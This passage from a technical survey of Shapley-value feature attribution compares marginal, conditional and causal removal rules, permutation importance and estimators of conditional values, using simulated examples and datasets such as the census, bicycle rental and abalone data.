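Their own solution is to group dependent features and give each group a single attribution. If the groups are independent of each other, the two removal rules give the same attributions. The coins would form one group, which gets 1/2 under both rules for all four models because the calculation never separates them. However, the explanation would no longer distinguish between the coins.

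### What trained models do away from their data

The model $k$ is made up, and the argument would matter less if real models behaved sensibly on inputs they had never seen. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) examines what trained models do on such inputs. It criticizes *permutation importance*, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001. This method shuffles one column of the dataset, runs the model on the altered rows, and records how much its error rises. The result describes a whole dataset instead of one prediction, but shuffling a column is still marginal removal of one feature. If the data include both gender and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model give predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

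Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that depends on ten features in a known way:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0\,x_6 + 0.5\,x_7 + 0.8\,x_8 + 1.2\,x_9 + 1.5\,x_{10} + \text{noise}$$

In one simulation, every feature ranged evenly from 0 to 1, so a feature with a larger coefficient mattered more. Random forests, small neural networks and linear models were trained on 2,000 rows, and this was repeated 50 times. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for all three kinds of model. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for the forests and networks ranked those two above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which had the same coefficient, and frequently above $x_9$, which had a larger one. The ranking stayed correct for the linear models.

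Hooker and Mentch prove that shuffling a feature in a fitted linear model gives an importance proportional to the feature's squared coefficient times its variance, however the features are correlated. So shuffling correlated features does no harm if the model is right everywhere, but it misleads when the model is flexible enough to be wrong where there are no data.

A smaller simulation shows how a random forest goes wrong. The outcome is $x_1$ plus a little noise, and $x_2$ is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$, much like the second coin. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which cuts the space of inputs into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training rows in a box. An input with a large $x_1$ and a small $x_2$ has hardly any training rows nearby, so the box around it has to stretch to reach some. In some trees it reaches rows where both features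 are large, and the prediction is about right, while in others it reaches rows where both are small, and the prediction is far too low. The forest's output in that corner therefore depends on $x_2$, and $x_2$ receives some permutation importance as a result. Neural networks fail differently, as Hooker and Mentch found when they trained 100 of them on such data and the predictions varied much more from one network to the next away from the data.

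The reply about different programs fits this case fairly well. The forest has learned a function that is not $x_1$ and that responds to $x_2$, and an auditor of the forest should want to know that. But people often use permutation importance to find out which measurements matter in the world, or which ones to keep, and for those purposes the answer is wrong. Hooker and Mentch give the example of predicting hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Permutation importance made temperature look important. When they instead trained a new forest on data with the temperature column shuffled and compared its accuracy with the original forest's, temperature looked quite unimportant. An analyst who used permutation importance to choose features might have kept temperature and dropped the year.

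Hooker and Mentch recommend either retraining the model without the feature's information or shuffling the feature in a way that preserves its dependence on the others. Both take more work, because the analyst has to fit something new. The subtitle of *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021) says that variable importance "requires at least one more model". These remedies also change what importance means. Suppose two coins are glued together and jointly determine the outcome. Retraining without one coin loses no accuracy, and redrawing one given the other changes nothing, so each gets an importance of zero. Hooker and Mentch therefore advise removing correlated features in pairs as well as individually.

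### Shuffling within limits

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes three newer remedies. One converts every feature to a bell-curve scale, predicts one feature from the others, shuffles only the prediction errors, and converts the result back. If the features depend on each other in a certain standard way (a *Gaussian copula*), the new rows follow the same distribution as the old ones. Another works on the same scale but generates *knockoffs*, artificial copies of the features that keep their pattern of correlations. The third moves a feature only to the ends of the narrow interval it already lies in, so the new input stays close to a real one.

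They tried all three on Hooker and Mentch's ten features. Shuffling prediction errors and using knockoffs both came close to the correct values for linear models and neural networks, but did so less reliably for forests. The interval method gave values far from the correct ones.

In the test by Borgonovo and colleagues, the correct importance of $x_1$ falls from 0.167 to 0.033 as its correlation with $x_2$ rises from 0 to 0.9, because at high correlation $x_2$ supplies most of the same information. Hooker and Mentch instead ranked the features by their coefficients, which puts $x_1$ level with $x_3$ at any correlation. A linear model with ordinary shuffling passes Hooker and Mentch's test but fails the newer one, because the newer test's correct values measure what $x_1$ adds to the other features instead of how strongly the outcome responds to it. Extrapolation error can't explain the failure,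 since the fitted linear model is right even where there are no data.

Borgonovo and colleagues' results on Boston house prices show large-scale extrapolation. The dataset has 506 entries and 13 features, and the average price is about 22.5. They fitted a linear regression on the features and all their pairwise products, which explained about 92% of the variance in held-out prices. Shuffling the feature for large-lot zoning raised the model's squared error by about 220, whereas predicting the average price for every house would give a squared error of only 84. When they shuffled prediction errors instead, the importance of zoning fell from 220 to 0.72, though with knockoffs it was still 54.

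SHAP's results for the same regression were equally strange. One house had a predicted price of 6.0, and its property-tax rate got an attribution of 448. Attributions must add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, a difference of about −16.5 here, so the other features' attributions had to total about −465. The model predicted a price of about −1,000 for one of the spliced inputs used to compute the 448.

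All of this is true of the regression, and it is a good reason not to use that regression on unusual houses. But huge numbers that nearly cancel do little to explain why this house got a 6.0. The problem is worse for some models than for others. Borgonovo and colleagues found that extrapolation had little effect overall on the explanations of a neural network and a random forest trained on the same houses, although ordinary shuffling still made one of the network's features look about four times as important as it did when they shuffled only prediction errors.

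### Outliers made by splicing

Frye and colleagues built a dataset in which the right explanation is known. It has 10,000 data points, each with 20 features and a hidden value of 0 or 1. In 99% of the points, all 20 features equal the hidden value plus a little noise. The other 1% are outliers, in which the first five features are based on the opposite value. They trained an *isolation forest*, a standard outlier detector, which told the two groups apart with 100% accuracy. An explanation of why it flagged a given outlier should be that the first five features disagree with the other fifteen, so they counted an explanation as wrong if those five did not get the five largest attributions.

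About a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level, and two thirds at the highest. Conditional removal had a much lower error rate at every level. In one example, marginal removal gave the seventh feature, which was normal, more credit than three of the five faulty ones.

The criterion is strict, since an explanation that finds four of the five features still counts as wrong. A random choice of five features would be right once in 15,504 tries. Frye and colleagues also knew the exact distribution of the data, so they tested conditional removal under the best possible conditions.

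Marginal removal fails here because it creates new outliers. Suppose it keeps features 6 to 10, which all equal 1, and fills in the rest from another data point. Half the time, that point's features equal 0, so the combined input is a mixture of ones and zeros, which the detector flags. The calculation is supposed to show what the detector does without the faulty features, but it has introduced new faults. Frye and colleagues describe this as uncontrolled behaviour off the manifold. That seems unfair, since a mixture of ones and zeros is an outlier and the detector is right to flag it. A marginal explanation can be misleading even when the model behaves well on impossible inputs.

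For the same reason, the argument that models with different outputs off the data are different models doesn't help much here. The detector did give those outputs, but if the features were sensors in a factory, an engineer would use the explanation to decide which sensors to check, and the marginal explanation would lead her to check one that works.

Frye and colleagues saw something similar with a network that classified 98% of handwritten digits correctly. With marginal removal, most of the attribution came from steps at which nearly all of the pixels were already in place, because the network could not reliably classify patchworks with fewer. With conditional removal, far fewer pixels were enough for the network to classify the digit, and the resulting maps showed the pen strokes clearly. These maps look better, but that is weaker evidence than the outlier test because nobody knows the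 correct map for this network.

### A model that ignores sex and predicts the same

The next experiment uses the US census data on about 49,000 people, with 13 features and a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Frye and colleagues compared it with an altered version that hardly responds to the entry for sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people and were equally accurate. Under marginal removal, the importance of sex fell to zero in the altered version. Conditional removal explained both networks similarly. (This freedom away from the data also allows developers to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature from marginal explanations on purpose.)

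Frye and colleagues call the marginal result problematic because models that behave alike on the data have the same gender bias.

Proponents of marginal removal have a strong answer here. The altered network does ignore the entry for sex, so zero is correct, and conditional removal can't detect the change. But most of any disadvantage women had would remain, because the prediction is the same for all but about 700 people. A reader who takes the zero as proof that the network treats women fairly is mistaken, but an auditor can avoid this mistake by examining the gap between men and women, as Datta and colleagues did.

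### Predictive information

Besides objecting to off-manifold queries, supporters of conditional removal have a positive account of what it measures. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas and colleagues want $v(S)$ to resemble the model's output as seen by someone who knows only the features in $S$. The guess at that output with the lowest expected squared error is its conditional expectation given those features, which is the value function for conditional removal.

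Covert and colleagues derive the same rule from the laws of probability. Most models estimate the probability of an outcome given all the features, and $v(S)$ can be read as the estimate given only those in $S$. These estimates must be consistent with one another, so although learning a feature's value may raise or lower the estimate, one can't expect in advance that it will lower it on average.

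Marginal removal breaks this rule for the model $x_1 x_2$ and the glued coins. With both coins removed, the expected output is 1/2. With the second coin kept, it is 1/2 if that coin shows 1 and 0 if it shows 0. These values average 1/4, so learning the second coin halves the estimate on average. Under conditional removal, the two values are 1 and 0, which average 1/2, as the rule requires. Covert and colleagues prove that conditional removal is the only method whose estimates are always consistent with one another under the data's actual distribution. Baseline removal is also consistent, but only under a distribution where every input equals the reference.

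Now suppose that the model is as good as it could be, so that $f(x)$ is the true probability of the outcome $y$ given $x$. Then

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(y \mid X)\ \big|\ X_S = x_S\,\big] = p(y \mid x_S)$$

The formula no longer depends on the model, only on the probability of the outcome given $x_S$, and a feature gets credit for changing that probability. If we score the model by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer, the average of $v(S)$ over the data equals, up to a constant, the *mutual information* between the features in $S$ and the outcome, a standard measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Each of the glued coins carries one bit of information about the outcome, and the two together also carry one bit, so the Shapley value gives each coin half a bit.

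Frye and colleagues checked this reading on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest to predict whether a person had taken LSD from whether they had taken each of ten other drugs. With only ten yes-or-no features, they could do conditional removal by filtering the rows. They then trained a separate forest for every subset of the ten features, 1,024 in all, and used Shapley values to divide the accuracy among the features according to how much each one added. The results agreed with the conditional values for the single original forest. (TreeSHAP, in the mode that needs no background dataset, roughly tracked the marginal values instead.)

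This confirms what conditional values measure and usefully shows that one model can stand in for 1,024, but it doesn't show that an explanation should measure predictiveness. A forest that didn't use the second coin would still be compared with forests trained on that coin alone. The simulations by Aas and colleagues have the same limit. They found that KernelSHAP was less accurate than every method that modelled the dependence once the correlation between three features passed 0.05, but they had defined the true answer as the conditional Shapley value. Janzing and colleagues assumed the opposite answer in their tests on linear models, which favoured marginal removal.

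Covert and colleagues concede the objection about unused features and write that other rules may be better for users who care about the mechanism behind a prediction.

A conditional explanation describes the model's outputs on realistic inputs, and it describes the world only to the extent that those outputs are correct. If a model returned 0 for both $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, conditional removal would give both coins zero attribution, however well they predict the actual outcome. But as models improve, their conditional explanations converge, so the explanation of an excellent model contains little information specific to that model.

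### Negative shares of accuracy

For their experiments on whole datasets, including the census and drug data, Frye and colleagues explained the probability that the model gave to the correct answer and averaged the attributions over many predictions. These averages add up to the accuracy the model would have if its answers were drawn at random according to its probabilities, minus a term that depends on how common each answer is. With marginal removal, some of the averages come out negative, so the natural reading of each one as a feature's share of the accuracy can fail.

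Their example involves disease severity, treatment intensity, and death. Some invented numbers show how the negative share arises. Half of the patients are severe cases, and 90% of severe cases get intensive treatment, as do 10% of mild cases. Intensive treatment lowers the risk of death from 20% to 10% in mild cases and from 90% to 80% in severe ones. The model predicts all of these risks exactly.

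| | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.217 | 0.140 |
| Treatment | −0.023 | 0.054 |
| Total | 0.194 | 0.194 |

The model correctly lowers its risk estimate for treated patients. But 73% of them die, because most are severe cases, so this adjustment alone usually moves the estimate away from the actual outcome. Marginal removal evaluates the adjustment alone and therefore gives treatment a negative share, −0.023. This is not a reason to delete the treatment column, because a model given only severity would have an accuracy of 0.692, and adding treatment would raise it to 0.694.

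Frye and colleagues found the same thing in real data on abalone, a kind of shellfish. They trained a neural network to tell older from younger animals using eight physical measurements, including four weights and three lengths that are tightly correlated. Marginal removal gave one measurement a large negative share, while conditional removal gave positive shares.

The argument that different models deserve different explanations does not apply here, because each case involves only one model. A better defence of the negative marginal number is that it shows the model uses treatment as a sign of survival, although treated patients die more often. That is true, and conditional removal hides it, because its positive value of 0.054 mostly reflects the information treatment gives about severity. The marginal number is wrong only as a measure of treatment's share of the model's accuracy.

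## Whether conditional removal can be carried out

Conditional removal is harder for most analysts than it was for Frye and colleagues, who had written the data's distribution themselves in the outlier test that favoured it, and who could filter rows on ten yes-or-no answers in the drug survey. A model with $d$ features has $2^d$ sets of features that might be kept. For all but two (the empty set and the full set), conditional removal requires the distribution of the removed features given the kept ones. With 14 features, that makes 16,382 conditional distributions, and *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* points out that analysts seldom know any of them. Marginal removal doesn't need them, because it draws the removed features' values from the rows of the dataset.

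So anyone who uses conditional removal on real data is using an estimate of it, and the estimators go wrong in different ways.

### Matching rows

Sundararajan and Najmi describe the most literal estimator. It starts with all the rows and adds the features one at a time, each time deleting the rows that differ from the explained input on the new feature. $v(S)$ is the average output on the remaining rows.

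With continuous measurements, the explained input may share no values with any other row. Conditioning on the first feature then leaves only the explained row. That feature gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average, and the later features get nothing. Each feature comes first equally often, so they all get equal credit, whatever the model does.

For example, without the glue, the two coins should get $(1/2, 0)$ under either removal rule. But if each coin's recorded value has a measurement error in the ninth decimal place, no two rows match, and row matching gives $(1/4, 1/4)$, the answer for glued coins. In effect, row matching treats every continuous dataset as if all its features were glued together.

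Sundararajan and Najmi tried treating two values as equal if they lay within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other. On their diabetes data, the choice of threshold changed the attributions, including the one for a blood measurement the model ignores. They found no clear way to choose the threshold.

### Assuming a shape for the data

Aas and colleagues proposed three alternatives. One, a kernel method, uses all the rows but gives more weight to those that resemble the explained input on the kept features. When many features are kept, hardly any row is close. A wider kernel brings in more rows but weakens the dependence the method is supposed to preserve. If the kernel is so wide that every row counts as close, the result is marginal removal.

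Their Gaussian method assumes that the features jointly follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, both of which are easy to estimate. The removed features $R$ are then also normal, with mean

$$\mu_R + \Sigma_{RS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S - \mu_S)$$

which amounts to predicting them from the kept features by linear regression. The third method assumes only a Gaussian copula, so each feature on its own can have any distribution. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, note that such a copula cannot represent a tendency for extreme values to occur together.

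The Gaussian method can miss other kinds of dependence completely. In the earlier example where $X_3 = X_1 X_2$, suppose that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent and standard normal. Their product is uncorrelated with each of them, so the method treats the three features as unrelated. For the explained input $(1, 2, 2)$, it would replace the last 2 with a random number and run the model on an impossible row, just as marginal removal does. The copula has the same problem.

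### Training another model

A more flexible approach is to train one generative network to fill in whatever features the analyst hides. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, trained the version that Frye and colleagues had proposed on small colour photographs. The generated images often altered the pixels they should have preserved, for example by changing the colour of a bird or the shape of a dog's ear. The analyst can paste the original pixels back in, but the result may be another splice of mismatched parts.

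Frye and colleagues' second proposal is to predict the model's output directly, without filling in the missing features. A second network, the *surrogate*, takes a real row with some features hidden and is trained to predict what $f$ returned for the complete row. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the conditional expectation, so the surrogate's output estimates $v(S)$. The method has a big advantage for anyone worried about unrealistic inputs, because $f$ runs only on real rows.

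Yeh and colleagues object that the surrogate's training leads back to row matching. For a set $S$, training minimizes

$$\sum_i \big(f(x^i) - g(x^i_S)\big)^2$$

where $x^i$ is the $i$-th row and $g$ is the surrogate. Consider one particular combination of kept values. Only the rows with exactly those values constrain $g$ there, and the number that minimizes their squared error is their average output. That is the row-matching estimate, and their Proposition 1 states that it is the exact optimum. If every value in the data is unique, a perfectly trained surrogate returns $f(x^i)$ however many features of row $i$ are hidden, as long as one remains. All the features then get equal credit again.

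The proof is correct, but Yeh and colleagues concede that a strongly regularized surrogate, one whose training discourages it from fitting every row exactly, may not reach this optimum. Almost any flexible model would minimize its training error by memorizing the training rows, and people who train such models take steps to prevent it. When Olsen and colleagues tested Frye and colleagues' surrogate in simulations, for example, they kept the version of the network with the lowest error on held-out rows. The proposition is therefore better read as a warning about overfitting than as a result about the surrogates people use. It also doesn't apply when the input being explained is from outside the surrogate's training data, since no row would match it.

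Yeh and colleagues also ran an experiment with the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, three independent standard normal features, and the input $(3, -3, 10)$. The model doesn't use the third feature, which is independent of the others, so its conditional attribution should be zero. Row matching gave it as much credit as each of the other two. A surrogate gave it more than that even with 100,000 data points, whereas baseline and marginal removal gave it little credit with only ten. Sampling from a smoothed version of the data gave nearly the right answer with more than 10,000 points.

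The example is extreme, because a value of 10 is ten standard deviations from the mean, and the surrogate was a nearest-neighbour method, which can only average over rows near the explained one. A linear surrogate would have done much better. Still, people often want explanations for unusual cases, which have the fewest similar rows to learn from.

A low error doesn't guarantee good attributions. Yeh and colleagues trained a surrogate for an income model and then altered its response to sex in sparse regions of the data. Its error on held-out data went from 0.0278 to 0.0277, but the importance of sex fell by more than half.

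### How the estimators compare

Olsen and colleagues compared all these approaches and added *separate regression*, which trains a new regression model for each set of kept features. Their main simulations used eight normally distributed features and 1,000 training rows, and they knew the true conditional Shapley values. When the features were correlated, the Gaussian-type methods were the most accurate in most setups, as expected, since their assumption was true. With a skewed distribution, the Gaussian method fell behind, and a generative network was second only to a method that assumed the correct distribution.

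The true values are unknown for real data, so they measured the average squared gap between $f(x)$ and the estimate of $v(S)$ on held-out rows. This equals the squared error of the estimate plus the variation in the output that the kept features cannot predict, which is the same for every method. The scores can therefore rank the methods, but they don't show how far the best one is from the true values.

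| Estimator | Abalone | Diabetes | Red wine | Census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal | 8.68 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Kernel | 1.54 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Gaussian | 1.35 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.22 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| Generative network | 1.18 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Best separate regression | 1.17 | 0.126 | 0.071 | 0.026 |
| Surrogate network (Frye and colleagues) | 1.24 | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.085 |
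| Surrogate network (Olsen and colleagues) | 1.17 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 |

Separate regression did best, especially when the regression had the same form as the model being explained, for example when both were random forests. But it needs a separate model for every set of features. On the census data, the best regression took 35 days of processor time, compared with five and a half days for the generative network and 70 minutes for marginal removal. It can be quick when there are few features. On the abalone data, the best regression took about two minutes, while the surrogate network with the same score took almost four days.

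Olsen and colleagues recommend marginal removal when the features are nearly independent, and a Gaussian-type method when the analyst knows roughly what distribution the data follow. Otherwise they suggest a generative method or separate regression. With many features, only surrogates and generative networks remain feasible, and Olsen and colleagues expect both to become less accurate. A newer option is TabPFN, a network pretrained on many synthetic tables. According to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, it often beats older estimators when used for separate regression but does worse as a single surrogate, probably because its training included few tables with whole columns missing.

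### Confidence intervals

An analyst who has to rely on an estimate would like to know its margin of error. In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, Agostino Gnasso derives confidence intervals for a feature's importance over a whole dataset. The value function is

$$V(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - v(S))^2\big]$$

so a set of features is worth more the better it predicts the model's output, and the Shapley values of $V$ divide up the variance of that output. For the glued coins, the variance is 1/4 and each coin gets 1/8.

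$v(S)$ is an average over a limited number of random draws, and the noise in that average inflates a direct estimate of the squared error. Gnasso splits the draws into two independent batches, computes the error $f - v$ from each, and multiplies the two errors, so that the noise cancels on average.

The proof that the intervals are valid assumes that the estimated dependence between features approaches the true dependence fast enough as the data grow. It also assumes that the features are continuous, with a joint density that stays above some positive minimum over a bounded region. This second assumption excludes features that obey an exact constraint, such as $X_3 = X_1 X_2$, even though marginal removal produces its most clearly impossible inputs under such constraints.

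With 500 rows and five independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true importance in 91% to 96% of simulations, depending on the feature. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, their coverage fell to 73% and 68%. In separate runs at the same correlation, more data reduced coverage for the first feature, from 76% with 500 rows to 46% with 2,000, because the intervals narrowed while the estimates stayed almost as scattered. Consistency would require this scatter to shrink, and it didn't between 1,000 and 2,000 rows, so vanishing bias is not enough to support Gnasso's claim that the estimator is consistent. For correlations this high, the advice is to report one importance for the whole group of features or to estimate the margin of error by resampling the data.

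Coverage also falls when the estimator assumes the wrong kind of dependence. For two features related mainly through their low values, coverage was 80% and 88% when the estimator assumed a Gaussian copula.

Gnasso criticizes popular software for defaulting to marginal removal, which "misattributes importance when features are dependent", but accepts that marginal and conditional removal answer different questions. The packages shapr and xplainfi can compute conditional importances. Neither supplies intervals with established coverage, and xplainfi's developers chose not to present the existing intervals as valid for inference.

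### When the estimate is worse than the extrapolation

Some conditional estimators are so inaccurate that marginal removal comes closer to the conditional values than they do. On the wine data, this was true of five of the 19 that Olsen and colleagues tried, and on the census data of three out of eight, including both surrogate networks. An analyst who used one of those would have done better by ignoring the dependence altogether. (Olsen and colleagues had not tuned the networks for the real datasets, and they scored the census results on only 162 people.)

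On the abalone and diabetes data, every conditional estimator beat marginal removal. The average correlation between features was 0.89 for abalone and 0.35 for diabetes, compared with 0.20 for wine and 0.06 for the continuous census features. So in these four datasets, estimation error was a larger problem than ignoring dependence only where the features were weakly correlated. In the simulations, marginal removal did relatively better with 100 training rows and relatively worse with 5,000 or more.

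Gnasso's results fit this pattern, although the conditional intervals were unreliable. In one simulation the model is $2x_1 + x_3$, and $x_2$, which the model doesn't use, has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. The true conditional importances of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 2.72 and 1.28. The conditional estimates averaged 2.77 and 1.25, while the marginal ones averaged 4.01 and 0.00. But the marginal estimates are almost exactly right for the marginal question, and their intervals were more reliable, with coverage of at least 90%.

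Conditional estimates don't seem especially prone to random variation between runs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) repeated conditional and marginal calculations five times each on fixed models of diabetes data. Two runs agreed on the three most important features in 83.9% of comparisons for conditional removal and 77.0% for marginal removal. The two methods used different numbers of samples, so the difference may not come from the removal rule. Repeating a calculation can't reveal an error that every run shares, such as a wrong assumption about the distribution.

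None of these comparisons measures the harm from extrapolation. The diabetes model in Olsen and colleagues' test is linear, so its outputs on spliced inputs are not strange, but marginal removal still scored 0.196 against 0.126 for the best estimator. That gap comes from the difference between the two definitions of $v(S)$.

Analysts who want the conditional values can use the held-out score as an easy safeguard. They can score marginal removal alongside the other candidates and reject any conditional estimator that scores worse than marginal removal.

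### Which features to count

Someone who knew every conditional distribution exactly would still have to decide which features to list, and that choice affects the attributions. The first coin's conditional attribution falls from 1/4 with two glued coins to 1/6 with three.

Kumar and colleagues work out the general case. A model has two features, $A$ and $B$, and somebody adds a third, $C$, that is always equal to $B$. Once either $B$ or $C$ is known, the other adds nothing, so $B$ gets credit only in orderings where it comes before $C$. Its attribution without $C$ on the list is

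$$\phi_B = \tfrac12\big[v(B) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(AB) - v(A)\big]$$

and with $C$ on the list it is

$$\phi_B = \phi_C = \tfrac13\big[v(B) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac16\big[v(AB) - v(A)\big]$$

In general, the attributions of $B$ and $C$ don't add up to what $B$ got alone. The attribution of $A$ changes too, because $A$ came before $B$ in half of the orderings but comes before both copies in only a third.

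Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore disagree. Suppose that a program approves applicants only if they have good credit ($A$) and are male ($B$), that half of all applicants meet each condition, and that the two are independent. $C$ is some innocent-looking feature that happens to match sex perfectly. For a man with good credit, the conditional attributions are as follows:

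| Features listed | Good credit | Male | Matching feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ | 0.375 | 0.375 | – |
| $A$, $B$ and $C$ | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The first auditor reports that sex matters as much as credit, and the second reports that it matters less than half as much. Both calculations are correct. If the program uses $B$ but not $C$, marginal removal assigns 0.375 to each of the first two features in both audits.

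One proposed remedy is to average only over orderings in which causes come before their effects. If being male causes the matching feature, $B$ always precedes $C$, and $C$ gets an attribution of zero. Kumar and colleagues write that the other attributions then return to what they were without $C$. In this example, that happens only if $C$ must also come after $A$. If the only requirement is that $B$ precede $C$, the three remaining orderings, weighted equally, give 0.417 to credit and 0.333 to sex. Either way, the analyst needs to know which features cause which others, and may not be able to learn this from the data alone.

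## Which causal question removal asks

The remedy for duplicated features puts causes before their effects, so it uses knowledge about the world to explain a program. Janzing and colleagues had argued that explaining a program requires no such knowledge. Both approaches use interventions, but on different things.

Suppose a program predicts a city's daily bicycle rentals from the season and the temperature. For a hot July day, we could ask what the program would return if we changed the season entry to winter and left the temperature at 28 degrees. We could also ask what it would have returned if it really had been winter, when the day would almost certainly have been colder. Janzing and colleagues ask the first kind of question, which is why they distinguish the true features from the values entered into the program. Tom Heskes and colleagues, in *Causal Shapley Values*, ask the second kind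 and deliberately drop that distinction.

There is also a question about the rentals themselves rather than the predicted rentals. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, distinguish it from the question about predictions. With $Y$ now standing for the real outcome, the three value functions are:

| What somebody changes, and what they watch | $v(S)$ | Causal knowledge needed |
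|---|---|---|
| The program's inputs; the prediction | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})]$ | none about the world |
| The features themselves; the prediction | $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$ | how the features affect each other |
| The features themselves; the real outcome | $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$ | how the features and the outcome affect each other |

The first row is marginal removal. The second gives *causal Shapley values*, and the third gives a variant called do-Shapley.

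### Letting the other features respond

To compute a causal Shapley value, the analyst needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each feature to the features it directly influences. Setting the features in $S$ cuts the arrows into them. The remaining features then take the values the graph implies, so setting $S$ changes its effects but not its causes. The usual Shapley formula turns the resulting $v(S)$ into attributions.

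A feature can now matter in two ways. Heskes and colleagues split the change that occurs when feature $i$ joins $S$ by inserting a halfway point,

$$h = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}},\, X_{\text{rest}}) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big]$$

where the program receives the new value of $i$ but the remaining features have not yet reacted to it. The *direct effect* is $h - v(S)$, and the *indirect effect* is $v(S \cup \{i\}) - h$. Marginal Shapley values contain only direct effects, because under marginal removal the other features never react.

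The split partly addresses the objection that an unused feature should get zero attribution. Under this rule an unused feature can have a nonzero attribution, but its direct part is always zero, so a reader who sees both parts can tell that the program doesn't use it.

### Four ways for two coins to match

If the two coins are literally glued together, they influence each other, since turning either one over turns the other. But the same data could arise without glue. Somebody might toss coin 1 and place coin 2 to match it, do the reverse, or toss a third coin and place both to match that one.

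For the program $f = x_1$ at the input $(1,1)$, only the entry for keeping only coin 2 depends on which causal story is true. That entry is the average value of coin 1 after someone sets coin 2 to 1. If coin 2 causes coin 1, the average is 1. If coin 1 causes coin 2, or a third coin determines both, setting coin 2 doesn't change coin 1, so the average is 1/2.

| Why the coins match | Causal | Conditional | Asymmetric, with conditional removal |
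|---|---|---|---|
| Coin 1 causes coin 2 | $(1/2,\ 0)$ | $(1/4,\ 1/4)$ | $(1/2,\ 0)$ |
| Coin 2 causes coin 1 | $(1/4,\ 1/4)$ | $(1/4,\ 1/4)$ | $(0,\ 1/2)$ |
| A third coin determines both | $(1/2,\ 0)$ | $(1/4,\ 1/4)$ | $(1/4,\ 1/4)$ |
| Each influences the other | $(1/4,\ 1/4)$ | $(1/4,\ 1/4)$ | $(1/4,\ 1/4)$ |

(The last column averages only over orderings that put known causes first.)

In the second row, coin 1's share is all direct effect and coin 2's is all indirect.

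Conditional removal gives the same result in every row because it uses only the joint distribution of the coins, which is the same in all four stories. Its result therefore can't substitute for a causal answer. When a third coin determines both, seeing a 1 on coin 2 is excellent evidence that coin 1 shows 1, but turning coin 2 over doesn't change coin 1.

Marginal removal gives $(1/2, 0)$ in every row, so it too is right about the world in some rows and wrong in others. Heskes and colleagues prove more generally that causal Shapley values equal marginal ones if hidden common causes produce all the dependence between features, and equal conditional ones if mutual influence produces all of it. So anyone who reads either kind as an answer about the world implicitly assumes a causal graph.

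Using a causal graph also doesn't avoid impossible inputs. If coin 2 causes coin 1, setting coin 1 to 1 leaves coin 2 at 0 half the time, so the program has to run on $(1,0)$. For the model $k$, which returns 10 on that input, the causal attributions are $(2.5, -2)$. So an explanation can be about the world and still depend on the model's outputs where there is no data.

### Two days at 13 degrees

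Heskes and colleagues tested their method on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They trained boosted decision trees on the long-term trend, two variables for the time of year and four for the weather. They then specified that the trend comes before the season and the season before the weather.

October 10 and December 3, 2012 were both about 13 degrees, and the model predicted about 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. Marginal removal gave almost the same explanation for both days, crediting nearly everything to temperature. Causal Shapley values credited both season and temperature, and they explained the two days differently because 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. The asymmetric version gave most of the credit to season.

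A simpler program with invented numbers shows where these differences come from. It ignores the season and predicts 100 more rentals for each extra degree. The average temperature is 15 degrees over the year, 17 in October and 8 in December. On a day at 13 degrees, the program predicts 200 fewer rentals than its average prediction over the year.

| | October: season | October: temperature | December: season | December: temperature |
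|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | −200 | 0 | −200 |
| Causal | +100 | −300 | −350 | +150 |
| Asymmetric | +200 | −400 | −700 | +500 |

In the asymmetric row, December lowers rentals by 700 and an unusually mild day adds back 500. The causal row averages this account with one in which somebody sets the temperature first and the season then makes no difference.

Heskes and colleagues prefer such explanations to the marginal one because people explain an event by contrasting it with what is normal in the circumstances. This reasonably describes what a bicycle company might want from an explanation. But only the marginal row lets a reader tell that this program does not use the season, unless the causal row is split into its direct and indirect parts. Heskes and colleagues left it to future user studies to test whether causal explanations serve practitioners better.

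### Putting causes first

The asymmetric version comes from Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*. Instead of counting every ordering $\pi$ of the features equally, they allow any weights $w(\pi)$ that add up to 1:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\big[v(\text{features up to and including } i) - v(\text{features before } i)\big]$$

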